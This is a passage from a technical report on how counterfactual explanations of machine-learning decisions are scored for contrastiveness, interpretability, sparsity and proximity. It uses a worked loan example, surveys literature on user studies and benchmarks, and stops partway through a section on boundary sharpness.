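# Measuring how contrastive and how interpretable counterfactual explanations are

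## Counterfactual explanations and the qualities to be measured

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision by comparing the case it was given (the original input) with a slightly altered version that it would have decided differently. Banks, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their decision rules from past records, to grant loans, flag patients and filter job applications. Many of these models combine so many quantities that nobody can follow the calculation. A counterfactual explanation can be understood without following it, because it only shows how a change to the input changes the decision.

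Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the classic example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it had the applicant earned £45,000. Writing with European data-protection law in mind, they saw three uses for such a statement: understanding the decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change next time. An explanation can serve one of these uses without serving another. An applicant who learns that the refusal depended on a debt of $25,000, when she really owes $5,000, has grounds for a complaint even though she has nothing to change. An applicant whose file is correct needs a change he can actually make. Anyone measuring the quality of an explanation therefore has to specify its purpose first.

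### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement in two parts: the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision. They consider the ideal one to be the statement that changes the values as little as possible, and they describe it as the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

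Finding it is a search problem. Write x for the original input, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model, y′ for the output the applicant would like to see, and d for some measure of the distance between two inputs. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the model's output gets further from the target, and the distance term grows as the candidate moves away from the applicant's real circumstances. The number λ sets how heavily the squared term counts relative to the distance term. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, which adjusts a model's weights to fit fixed data, this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the data point.

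Two features of this recipe matter when scoring its results. First, the formula does not specify the distance function d, and Wachter and colleagues offered theirs only as a sensible first choice. Second, searches that start from different points can end at different points, so one refusal may have several counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues often recommend showing a varied set. Scoring one explanation is therefore not enough to score the method that produced it.

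The recipe is not meant to identify causes outside the model, and any single result covers only part of the model's behavior. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. For two Black students, the explanations changed the student's race as well as the exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. For three white students, the explanations changed only the exam score, but this does not show that race played no part.

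### One applicant, three explanations

A small invented case makes it easier to see how scores differ. The lender, the applicant and the formula are all fictitious. The model computes

z = 0.08 (income − 50) − 0.10 (debt − 20) + 0.02 (credit score − 650)

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and converts z into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When z is zero, p is 0.5, and the lender approves at 0.5 or above. The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 25 and a credit score of 640. The three terms come to −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, so z is −1.5, p is 0.18, and the lender refuses.

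| | Income | Debt | Credit score | z | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 40 | 25 | 640 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Refusal |
| Counterfactual A | 60 | 25 | 640 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Approval |
| Counterfactual B | 45 | 20 | 680 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Approval |
| Counterfactual C | 60 | 10 | 640 | 1.6 | 0.83 | Approval |

A, B and C are all valid counterfactuals, meaning that each changes the decision to the intended outcome. A makes one large change, B makes three modest ones, and C changes two features and ends well inside the approval region. Later sections score all three, and which one ranks best depends on the score used.

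None of them is strictly the closest counterfactual. If only the income changes, the applicant reaches the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the decision switches) at $58,750, so A overshoots it by $1,250 to give a round number. Some people might well prefer the round number, but the distance formula doesn't account for this preference.

### Why this rather than that

The argument that people want explanations of this kind comes from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton pointed out that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that a cause can answer one such question but not another about the same event. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when other countries with a drought have none. The government's failure to store food might explain that difference.

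Some researchers in artificial intelligence had already worked on programs that answer "why not?" questions. The computer scientist Tim Miller made the wider argument for such programs in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation. He argues that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen. Following Lipton, he calls the event that happened the "fact" and the one that did not the "foil". For the loan applicant, the fact is refusal and the foil is approval. The foil is an outcome and differs from the counterfactual, which is a set of inputs that would have led to that outcome, such as an income of 60 with the same debt and credit score.

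People often leave the foil unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than Michael opening it", and each version needs its own answer. This ambiguity is unlikely when a model can only approve or refuse. If the model could also refer the case to a loan officer, a researcher would have to specify the foil before scoring an explanation. Applicants may also compare themselves with somebody else ("why me and not my colleague?") or with their own past. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, treats those as a separate type of question because both events happened, in different situations. The usual counterfactual explanation addresses only the applicant's own case and an outcome that did not occur.

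Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who questions whether all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories could handle them even if they were. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, with no hidden foil, because they are curious about how it fits into the world. The dispute matters little in the loan case, since a refused applicant who expected approval is asking a clearly contrastive question. It matters more for a regulator who wants to know how the model works in general, because even an excellent counterfactual explanation of one refusal might leave that question mostly unanswered.

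### Two senses of "contrastive", three of "interpretable"

Researchers use "contrastive" both for the form of an explanation and for how well it works. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the form, and defines the contrastive explanations of an input as all the plausible inputs to which the model gives a different decision. Under this definition, one explanation can't be more contrastive than another, because every input in the set qualifies equally.

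The other sense, called "contrastiveness", is a matter of degree. It is how well an explanation separates the actual outcome from the foil. An explanation can answer a contrastive question and still separate the two poorly. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. The beak and feathers don't explain why it chose crow rather than magpie, because magpies have them too, but the magpie's white colouring does separate the two birds. Both examples reflect a condition that Lipton proposed in 1990, that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening.

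In the loan case, "your credit score is only 640" separates refusal from approval poorly, since the model approves both A and C at 640. C is harder to judge because its probability of 0.83 puts it furthest from refusal, which suggests a clean separation, but it doesn't show the applicant that either of its changes would be enough alone. The income of 60 would be enough without the lower debt, and the debt of 10 would just be enough without the higher income.

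"Interpretable" is even less clearly defined. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) report in *Interpretability and Explainability* that the machine-learning community has no agreed definition of it. The term has at least three meanings in work on counterfactuals.

An "interpretable" explanation sometimes means a short one. Wachter and colleagues favour distance functions that leave most variables unchanged, arguing that people find the resulting explanations easier to understand. Scores for sparsity (the number of features changed) follow this reasoning, as do, more loosely, scores for proximity (the distance from the original input). In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey of 100 methods for generating them, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) object that the preference for few changes rests on intuition, sometimes with a passing reference to research on working memory.

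Sometimes it means resembling real data, which this report calls plausibility. Keane and colleagues give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense.

Interpretability sometimes refers to human understanding. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in terms they can understand.

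Counterfactual A is the shortest of the three. Whether it resembles real applicants depends on the lender's files, where people who earn 60, owe 25 and have a score of 640 could be common or rare. Neither fact settles whether the applicant, having read A, could say what the model would do with an income of 55. (It would refuse, at p = 0.43.)

Feasibility, meaning whether the person could make the changes, is a separate quality. Karimi and colleagues distinguish two questions a refused applicant might ask: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have produced that profile. The search recipe answers only the first, because it changes each feature as if doing so had no effect on the others. But paying off debt may also raise a credit score, and a new job may change both. Answering the second question requires knowledge of how the features affect one another, which the lender's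 model doesn't contain.

### From a quality to a score

Measuring any of these qualities involves naming it, choosing a score for it, and checking that the score tracks it. There are many scores to choose from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for AI explanations of all kinds, and sorted those metrics into 41 groups. They also complain that researchers use "interpretability", "comprehensibility", "transparency" and similar words inconsistently, which is a failure at the naming step.

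The check involves measurement validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users say it measures, and reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. High reliability does not establish validity. For example, everyone who counts the changed features in B gets three, so the count is perfectly reliable. Whether it also measures how well applicants understand B is an open question that can only be answered with evidence about applicants.

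Asking people to rate explanations measures the quality of interest more directly, but usually less reliably. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with the rater's cultural background. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an explanation may work better for one task than for another. Disagreement among similar people who rate the same explanation for the same task is a clearer sign of low reliability.

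Checks can also be circular. Keane and colleagues note that the metric in a paper often directly parallels the claim it should support. For example, a team might design a method to keep counterfactuals close to the training data, call the results plausible, and support this with a metric for closeness to the training data. The method does well on this metric, but nobody has tested whether people find the results plausible. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard metrics with people's ratings and found generally weak correlations.

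### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and their scheme remains among the most common in the field.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed metric, such as the three changes in B, as a proxy for the quality of interest, without involving people. It costs little and avoids the approvals that experiments on people require. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have supported the metric, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where an experiment would be unethical.

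Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task. A researcher might recruit online volunteers who don't want a loan, show them refusals with explanations, and record a human measure (test answers, ratings or choices). Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest tasks such as choosing the better of two explanations and forward simulation, in which the person predicts the model's decision on a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person works out what would have to change for the model to decide differently, or predicts the decision on an altered case. Lay volunteers cost less than experts and there are more of them, so samples can be larger. The researcher can also control how hard the task is.

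Application-grounded evaluation observes real users doing the real task. In the lender's case, the users would be applicants it had refused, and the evaluation might measure how many of them find an error in their file or later obtain a loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline here, namely how much explanations from other humans help people with the same task. Counterfactual A would therefore be compared with what a competent loan officer would have told the applicant.

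Evidence from the less demanding levels of evaluation depends on evidence from the more demanding ones. A low feature count is a reason to prefer A only if studies with people have shown that low counts help, and a result from volunteers matters to the lender only if the volunteers resemble applicants in the relevant way. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links between levels as open problems.

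People are, however, poorly placed to judge facts about the model, such as whether A is a valid counterfactual. Running the model on A settles that question. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that someone who sees an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

### How often researchers ask people

Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that 36 (31%) included any study with users, and only 21% tested a specific method on users. Many of the studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it with users, and just 7 tested it against another method with users. The 21% is probably these 25 papers as a share of all 117, although in the abstract Keane and colleagues apply it to the 100 methods.

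The 7% matters most to someone choosing between methods. Comparing counterfactuals against no explanation at all can show that they help, but not whether a method that produces explanations like A serves people better than one that produces explanations like C. Keane and colleagues also thought many of the studies were weak, with too few participants, poor statistics or designs that others could not reproduce, and they found that the share of papers with user studies fell as the field grew. Four years later, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still used the 21% and the 7% to describe the state of the field.

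A newer and much larger count covers all of explainable AI, including counterfactuals. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 had terms suggesting human involvement in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and found some kind of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

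The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low, and makes more sense as a lower bound than as an estimate. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" next to "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" but used none of the listed pairs. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated with users, nearly thirty times their own figure, though leading conferences may not be typical.

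Thirteen of the 128 papers they read did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three experts. In many of the evaluations, participants only had to say yes or no to whether they found the output explainable, or choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative.

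## Sparsity and proximity: measuring how much is changed

Few researchers test their explanations on people, so most comparisons between methods rely on computed metrics. Two of the most common, sparsity and proximity, measure how much a counterfactual changes the original input, but the smallest change by one metric is often not the smallest by the other.

### Counting changes and adding them up

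Write xₖ for the value of feature k in the original input and x′ₖ for its value in the counterfactual. Sparsity is a simple count, which mathematicians call the L0 distance:

L0 = the number of features k for which x′ₖ ≠ xₖ

The count ignores the size of each change, so a one-dollar rise in income adds as much as a $20,000 rise. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes one remedy, which is to treat two values as equal if they are within 1% of each other.

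Proximity takes size into account. Dollars and credit-score points have different units, so the formula first divides each change by a scale rₖ. There are two usual ways to combine the results:

L1 = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rₖ

L2 = √ Σ ((xₖ − x′ₖ) / rₖ)²

L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, like the length of a walk along a street grid. L2 is the straight-line distance. On either measure, a smaller number means a closer counterfactual.

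A counterfactual that changes few features should give the applicant little to read and remember, and one at a short distance should describe a situation much like her own, which she can easily imagine and perhaps reach. Brughmans and Martens (2021) argue in *NICE*, a paper on a method for generating counterfactuals, that advice to get an $8,000 raise is better than advice to get a $10,000 one. Both change a single feature, so they differ in proximity but not in sparsity.

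Wachter and colleagues offer another interpretation of L1 distance for an applicant who suspects a mistake in her file. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution (in which large errors are rarer than small ones), the L1-closest counterfactual is the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision, so it shows her which features to check first. Real files fit these assumptions only roughly, since a clerk can make a large error just by typing an extra zero.

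The simplest way to scale a change is to divide it by the feature's range, the gap between its largest and smallest values in the data. Suppose the lender's applicants span 50 in income, 50 in debt (both in thousands of dollars) and 300 in credit score. Counterfactual A raises income by 20, which scales to 20/50 = 0.40. Counterfactual B changes income by 5, debt by 5 and credit score by 40, which scales to 5/50 + 5/50 + 40/300 = 0.33.

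| | Features changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L1 if the income range is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Counterfactual C | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is the sparsest and B is the closest.

### The scale can decide the ranking

The last column of the table shows what happens if the income range is 100 instead of 50. A is now closer than B, although the applicant, the model and the explanations are the same. A single very rich applicant in the lender's files could widen the range this much.

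To limit the influence of such outliers, Wachter and colleagues scale each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD for income is the median of the applicants' distances from the median income. Suppose the MAD is 15 for income, 10 for debt and 40 for credit score. The L1 distances are then 1.33 for A, 1.83 for B and 2.83 for C, so A is again the closest.

Dividing by the MAD fails when more than half of the applicants share a value, as they probably would for past bankruptcies, because the MAD is then zero. Calculating the MAD also requires the training data, as Artelt and Hammer (2019) point out in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, so an outside auditor who can only query the model can't do it.

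The choice of distance matters as much when generating counterfactuals as when scoring them. Wachter and colleagues tried several on their law-school network, asking what would give each student an average predicted grade. For one white student they got the following results, with race fixed at one of its two real values:

| | Earlier grade average | Entrance-exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2.7 | 18.3 |
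| L2 without scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| L2 scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1 scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search mostly changes the grade average, because grades span a few points and exam scores span dozens. The result is a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale.

Even a scale that handles outliers well is based on the data rather than the applicant's circumstances. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two competing lenders. A year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's. The lenders might give the same person different explanations, and neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to get a raise or stay another year. Barocas and colleagues think the most sensible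 scale would measure the money, effort or time a change takes. This varies from person to person, so some researchers ask users for their own weights.

Categories need a separate rule, since one can't subtract "renting" from "owning". Brughmans and Martens add 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes, and use range-scaled differences for numbers, so each feature contributes between 0 and 1. A change of category counts as much as moving a number across its entire range. If the loan model also used housing status, a switch from renting to owning would add 1.0, more than all the changes in C combined. That may be reasonable for buying a house, but a new phone contract would also add 1.0. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) reports separate proximity scores for categories and numbers, which avoids having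 to decide how much one counts relative to the other.

### Why L1 favors one change and L2 favors many

Finding the counterfactual that really is closest to the applicant shows how the distance formula affects the number of changes.

The applicant's z is −1.5, so she needs to gain 1.5 to reach the decision boundary. Using the original ranges, moving across the full range of income would add 0.08 × 50 = 4 to z. The same calculation gives 5 for debt and 6 for credit score. L1 distance counts each unit of change equally, whichever feature it is in, so she should change only her credit score, which adds the most to z per unit. She needs 1.5/6 = 0.25 of the range, which is 75 points, for a score of 715. Changing only her debt would take a distance of 0.30, changing only her income would take 0.375, and no combination of changes would take less than 0.25.

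The L2 distance is smaller when the change is spread across the features, because the formula squares each change and the square of a small number is tiny. At the closest point, the features have changed in the proportions 4 : 5 : 6. Income rises to about 43.9, debt falls to 20.1 and the credit score rises to 675, at an L2 distance of 0.17. Changing only the credit score would require a distance of 0.25. Someone who chooses L2 for this model is therefore also choosing an explanation with three changes, perhaps without realizing it.

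With two features, the points at equal L1 distance from the applicant form a diamond whose corners lie where only one feature changes. As the diamond grows, a corner usually touches a straight boundary first, so the closest counterfactual usually changes one feature. The points at equal L2 distance form a circle, which has no corners. With a curved boundary, the L1-closest point may change several features, but it still tends to change few. Wachter and colleagues used L1 distance on a diabetes model with eight inputs. Two of the three explanations they print change one input, and the third changes two.

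The scale also matters here, because changing it can give the applicant completely different advice. If the income range is 100, the return on income is 8, and the L1-closest counterfactual raises income by $18,750 and leaves the credit score alone.

### Decision sparsity

One can shorten an explanation by directly minimizing the number of features it uses. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which measures how few features are needed to explain one decision, however many the model uses overall. They call this decision sparsity.

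The calculation starts with a reference, which is a typical case, such as the average of the people who received the other decision. One replaces the applicant's values with the reference's values, first one at a time, then in pairs, and so on until the decision changes. The SEV is the smallest number of replacements that works. (Sun and colleagues call this version SEV⁻. Their SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts how many of the applicant's values it takes to produce her decision.)

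Suppose the typical approved applicant has an income of 65, a debt of 15 and a credit score of 690. Replacing only the income brings z to 0.5, and the model approves, so the SEV is 1. Replacing only the debt or only the credit score leaves z at −0.5.

This gives shorter explanations than a search for the closest counterfactual because a large change counts the same as a small one. On German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features, the average SEV⁻ was between 1.29 and 1.74 for four ordinary models, three of which used up to all 20 features. Sun and colleagues also compared SEV with DiCE, the method of Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. DiCE changed more features on average, and some of its explanations were absurd. For one man, it raised the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5 to get a prediction that he would not reoffend.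 The SEV explanation lowered his number of prior offenses from 2 to 1.

Some decisions have no such explanation. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and sex on COMPAS, 34% of cases kept the same prediction even after every other feature matched the reference. Retraining the model with a penalty for high SEVs reduced this share to 3%, but test accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They describe this as little loss, but it might matter in court.

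A reference can also be far from the person. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), who extend the score in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old who learns that a credit history of 15 years, instead of 3, would have changed the decision. Closer references tend to give longer explanations. If the typical approved applicant in the loan example earned 55 instead of 65, no single replacement would be enough, and the SEV would be 2. Sun, Wang and Rudin's main remedy for distant references is to cluster the people with the other decision and use the center of the nearest cluster as the reference.

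They compared both versions with older methods on a home-loan dataset with 23 features:

| Method | Features changed | Largest change in any one number (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 23 | 0.01 |
| DiCE | 3.27 | 1.15 |
| SEV, one reference | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| SEV, clustered references | 2.21 | 1.82 |

Clustering reduced the number of features changed here without making the explanations closer to the original input. On another dataset, it cut the largest change from 22.62 to 2.86, while the number of features changed rose slightly from 1.18 to 1.34. The count of 23 for the oldest method is probably somewhat unfair, because a numerical search rarely leaves a value exactly unchanged. Allowing a small tolerance might remove many of those changes. Sun, Wang and Rudin acknowledge that the older methods were not designed for sparsity.

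### Edits to text and images

A text has no fixed list of features, so researchers count changes to words. In an early example that Wachter and colleagues describe, Martens and Provost removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". The natural score there is the number of words removed. Edit distance, a more general measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Changing "the film was terrible" to "the film was great" takes one edit, but so does changing "terrible" to "awful", which barely changes the meaning. Researchers can instead have a language model convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are. This tracks meaning better, but a reader can't check it by hand.

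For images, one can count the changed pixels or compute the L1 or L2 distance between the original and changed pixel values. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also lists the inverse of SSIM, a similarity score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. All of these can be very low for changes that nobody can see. The number of named attributes that change better matches what a viewer notices. Turning a magpie into a crow changes thousands of pixels but perhaps only one attribute, the white plumage. A person or another model has to label the attributes first, and any labelling errors carry over into the count.

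### Can language models find their own smallest changes?

A language model can also make the decision itself, and users can then ask it for a counterfactual. Checking whether its answer is the smallest possible change is hard in ordinary text, because there are too many alternatives to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables. They asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to predict incomes, house prices or heart disease from two to four features, and ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. This gave them each model's full decision boundary, and so the closest valid counterfactual for every case.

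Mayne and colleagues' main score is excess distance, which is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the closest valid one. This corrects for cases that start far from the boundary and need a large change whatever the method. In the loan example, the smallest possible L1 distance is 0.25, so the excess is 0.15 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.45 for C. Instead of L1, Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which averages the range-scaled differences rather than adding them.

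When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was rarely the closest (2.9% of the time on average). The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were valid in every case, but their excess distances averaged 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tasks, where 1 is the full span of the data. Asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Similarly, the refused applicant would learn almost nothing about the boundary from being told, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with the highest income, the lowest debt and the best credit score on file.

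When instructed to make the smallest possible change, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. The models found a closest counterfactual 14.9% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues tested possible reasons. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. An unstable boundary doesn't explain it either, because 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also read 30 of another model's reasoning transcripts and found no attempt to predict its own decision. The transcripts often described the decision as if some other model would make it. Telling that model to predict its own answers raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

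These results may not apply to the much stronger models released since then. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and performance on this task, so we can't assume that newer models do better without testing them. A model that can run fresh copies of itself could test its candidate counterfactuals instead of guessing, which would turn the task back into an ordinary search.

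### How few changes are few enough?

The usual argument for sparsity is that attention and memory are limited. Sun and colleagues, and Brughmans and Martens, cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. This is a good reason to avoid explanations with 23 changes, but a weak reason to prefer A to B, because three changes are well within the limit.

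Keane and Smyth are stricter and call a counterfactual "good" only if it changes at most two features. They looked for such counterfactuals in standard datasets by pairing real cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in one or two features, and most differed in more than five. A limit of two therefore rules out most real cases as explanations, so a method usually has to construct artificial ones. Barocas and colleagues report a looser limit among American lenders, whose refusal notices give at most four reasons in practice.

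There is also evidence that people like longer explanations. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, collected explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and other websites and asked people to judge them. Simplicity did not predict which explanations people thought were good, and people preferred those with more causes. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. By that standard, A is a poor account of the refusal, because it mentions the applicant's income but not her debt or credit score, which also counted against her.

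This doesn't refute the case for sparsity, since explaining why something happened is different from listing what to change. The applicant may well want both a full account of the refusal and a short list of steps to take. But leaving features out can harm even someone who only wants advice. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that she should earn more and owe less, but not that the lender also considers how long she has been in her job. She might change jobs to earn more, and the lender might refuse her again.

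Overall, I think the evidence supports avoiding very long lists much more strongly than it supports ranking one change above two or three.

### How benchmarks report the scores

*Recourse Bench*, by Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), compares 27 methods, using up to 50 unfavorable decisions for each combination of method, dataset and model. It reports the average L0 as sparsity and the average L2 as proximity, along with the share of cases where the method found a valid counterfactual. On a credit dataset with 20 encoded features and a linear model, CoGS changed 1 feature on average, at an L2 distance of 0.33. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed 7.7 features at a distance of 0.13, the shortest of all. The two measures rank these methods differently partly because spreading a change over many features lowers the L2 distance.

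Scores from different papers are hard to compare because "sparsity" doesn't always mean the number of changes. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses the word for the proportion of features left unchanged, so A would score 0.67 and higher would be better. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports L0 for categorical features and L1 for numerical ones and calls both sparsity, although most researchers would call the L1 measure proximity. *DiCoFlex* (2025) gives separate sparsity scores for categorical and continuous features, and its method does better on one than on the other.

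Even when papers use the same measure on the same method, their results can differ a lot. On COMPAS with a linear model, the method of Wachter and colleagues changes 1 feature on average in *Recourse Bench* and 5 in *Improving Decision Sparsity*. The two teams used different software and may have allowed different features to change. A feature count from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a method tested in another.

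Failures can also distort the averages. As *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* points out, a difficult case may need a large change, which worsens the average of a method that solves it but doesn't affect the average of a method that fails. The "smallest change" results of Mayne and colleagues are an extreme example. The average excess distance of o3 fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of its answers were valid, and Mayne and colleagues note that these tended to be for cases already near the boundary. In *Recourse Bench*, the method of Wachter and colleagues has an average L2 of 0.07 on COMPAS with a neural network, against 0.22 for CoGS, but it succeeded in 74% of cases and CoGS in all of them. Finding out which method makes smaller changes would require comparing them on the cases that both solved.

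## Contrastiveness and the sharpness of the decision boundary

Unlike sparsity and proximity, contrastiveness and boundary sharpness depend on how far the model's output moves. Boundary sharpness is how steeply the predicted probability changes as an input crosses the decision boundary.

Neither contrastiveness nor interpretability has a single agreed metric, and researchers also disagree on what to call contrastiveness and how to classify it. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the name "discriminativeness" for something very close to it, and mention another team that calls the same property "unambiguity". Dembinsky and colleagues classify contrast scores under plausibility, while an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues lists contrastivity as a separate property. The metrics below measure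 different things, and they don't all give the same loan explanation the best score.

### The change in probability

The simplest approach is to compare the model's probabilities before and after the change. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give a version that also works for models with more than two outcomes. Write p for the probabilities on the original input and q for those on the altered one:

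normalised contrast = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

Each fraction is the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the change moved the model from the fact toward the foil.

The division matters when a third outcome is possible. Suppose a lender's model can also refer cases to a loan officer, and it gives an applicant probabilities of 0.50 for refusal, 0.40 for referral and 0.10 for approval. A change to her file shifts these to 0.20, 0.76 and 0.04. The probability of refusal has fallen by 0.30, but refusal is still five times as likely as approval, so the normalised contrast between them is zero. The change helps to explain why the model refused her rather than referring her, but not why it refused her rather than approving her.

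A simpler score, prediction gain, is the change in the foil's probability, q(foil) − p(foil). Here it is −0.06. With only two outcomes, prediction gain and normalised contrast are equal. The online catalogue from DFKI lists a third variant, the model's confidence in the target outcome at the counterfactual. This variant does not account for the model's original prediction for the applicant.

Jacovi and colleagues devised their formula to study language classifiers rather than to grade counterfactual explanations. One of their models reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models trained for this task tend to predict entailment when the sentences share many words. The team removed the information about shared words from the model's internal representation, kept only the part that separates the fact from the foil, and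 measured the contrast. With entailment as the fact, the score was 0.433 against neutral and 0.006 against contradiction. Shared words therefore helped the model choose entailment over neutral but made almost no difference to its choice between entailment and contradiction, which a score that didn't specify the foil would not have shown.

In the loan example, the probability of refusal falls by 0.34 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.65 for C. C scores highest because it goes furthest past the decision boundary. The formula doesn't penalize C for changing the input about twice as much as B (an L1 distance of 0.70 against 0.33) or for including a change that the applicant doesn't need. It also doesn't penalize unrealistic inputs. A credit score of 1,000 would raise the probability of approval to 0.997 and give a contrast of 0.81, but the usual American scale stops at 850.

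One response is to divide the contrast by the distance. This gives 0.86 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.93 for C, so B is now the best. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a score by Liu and colleagues for explanations of graphs, which also divides a change in output by a distance. Dividing by distance stops a method from scoring well merely by making larger changes, but it brings back the problems of choosing a scale for each feature.

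### Steepness at the crossing

Boundary sharpness concerns the point where the decision switches. To score it, one can follow the straight path from the original input to the counterfactual and take the slope of the approval probability at the crossing:

sharpness = (change in probability) / (change in distance), where p = 0.5

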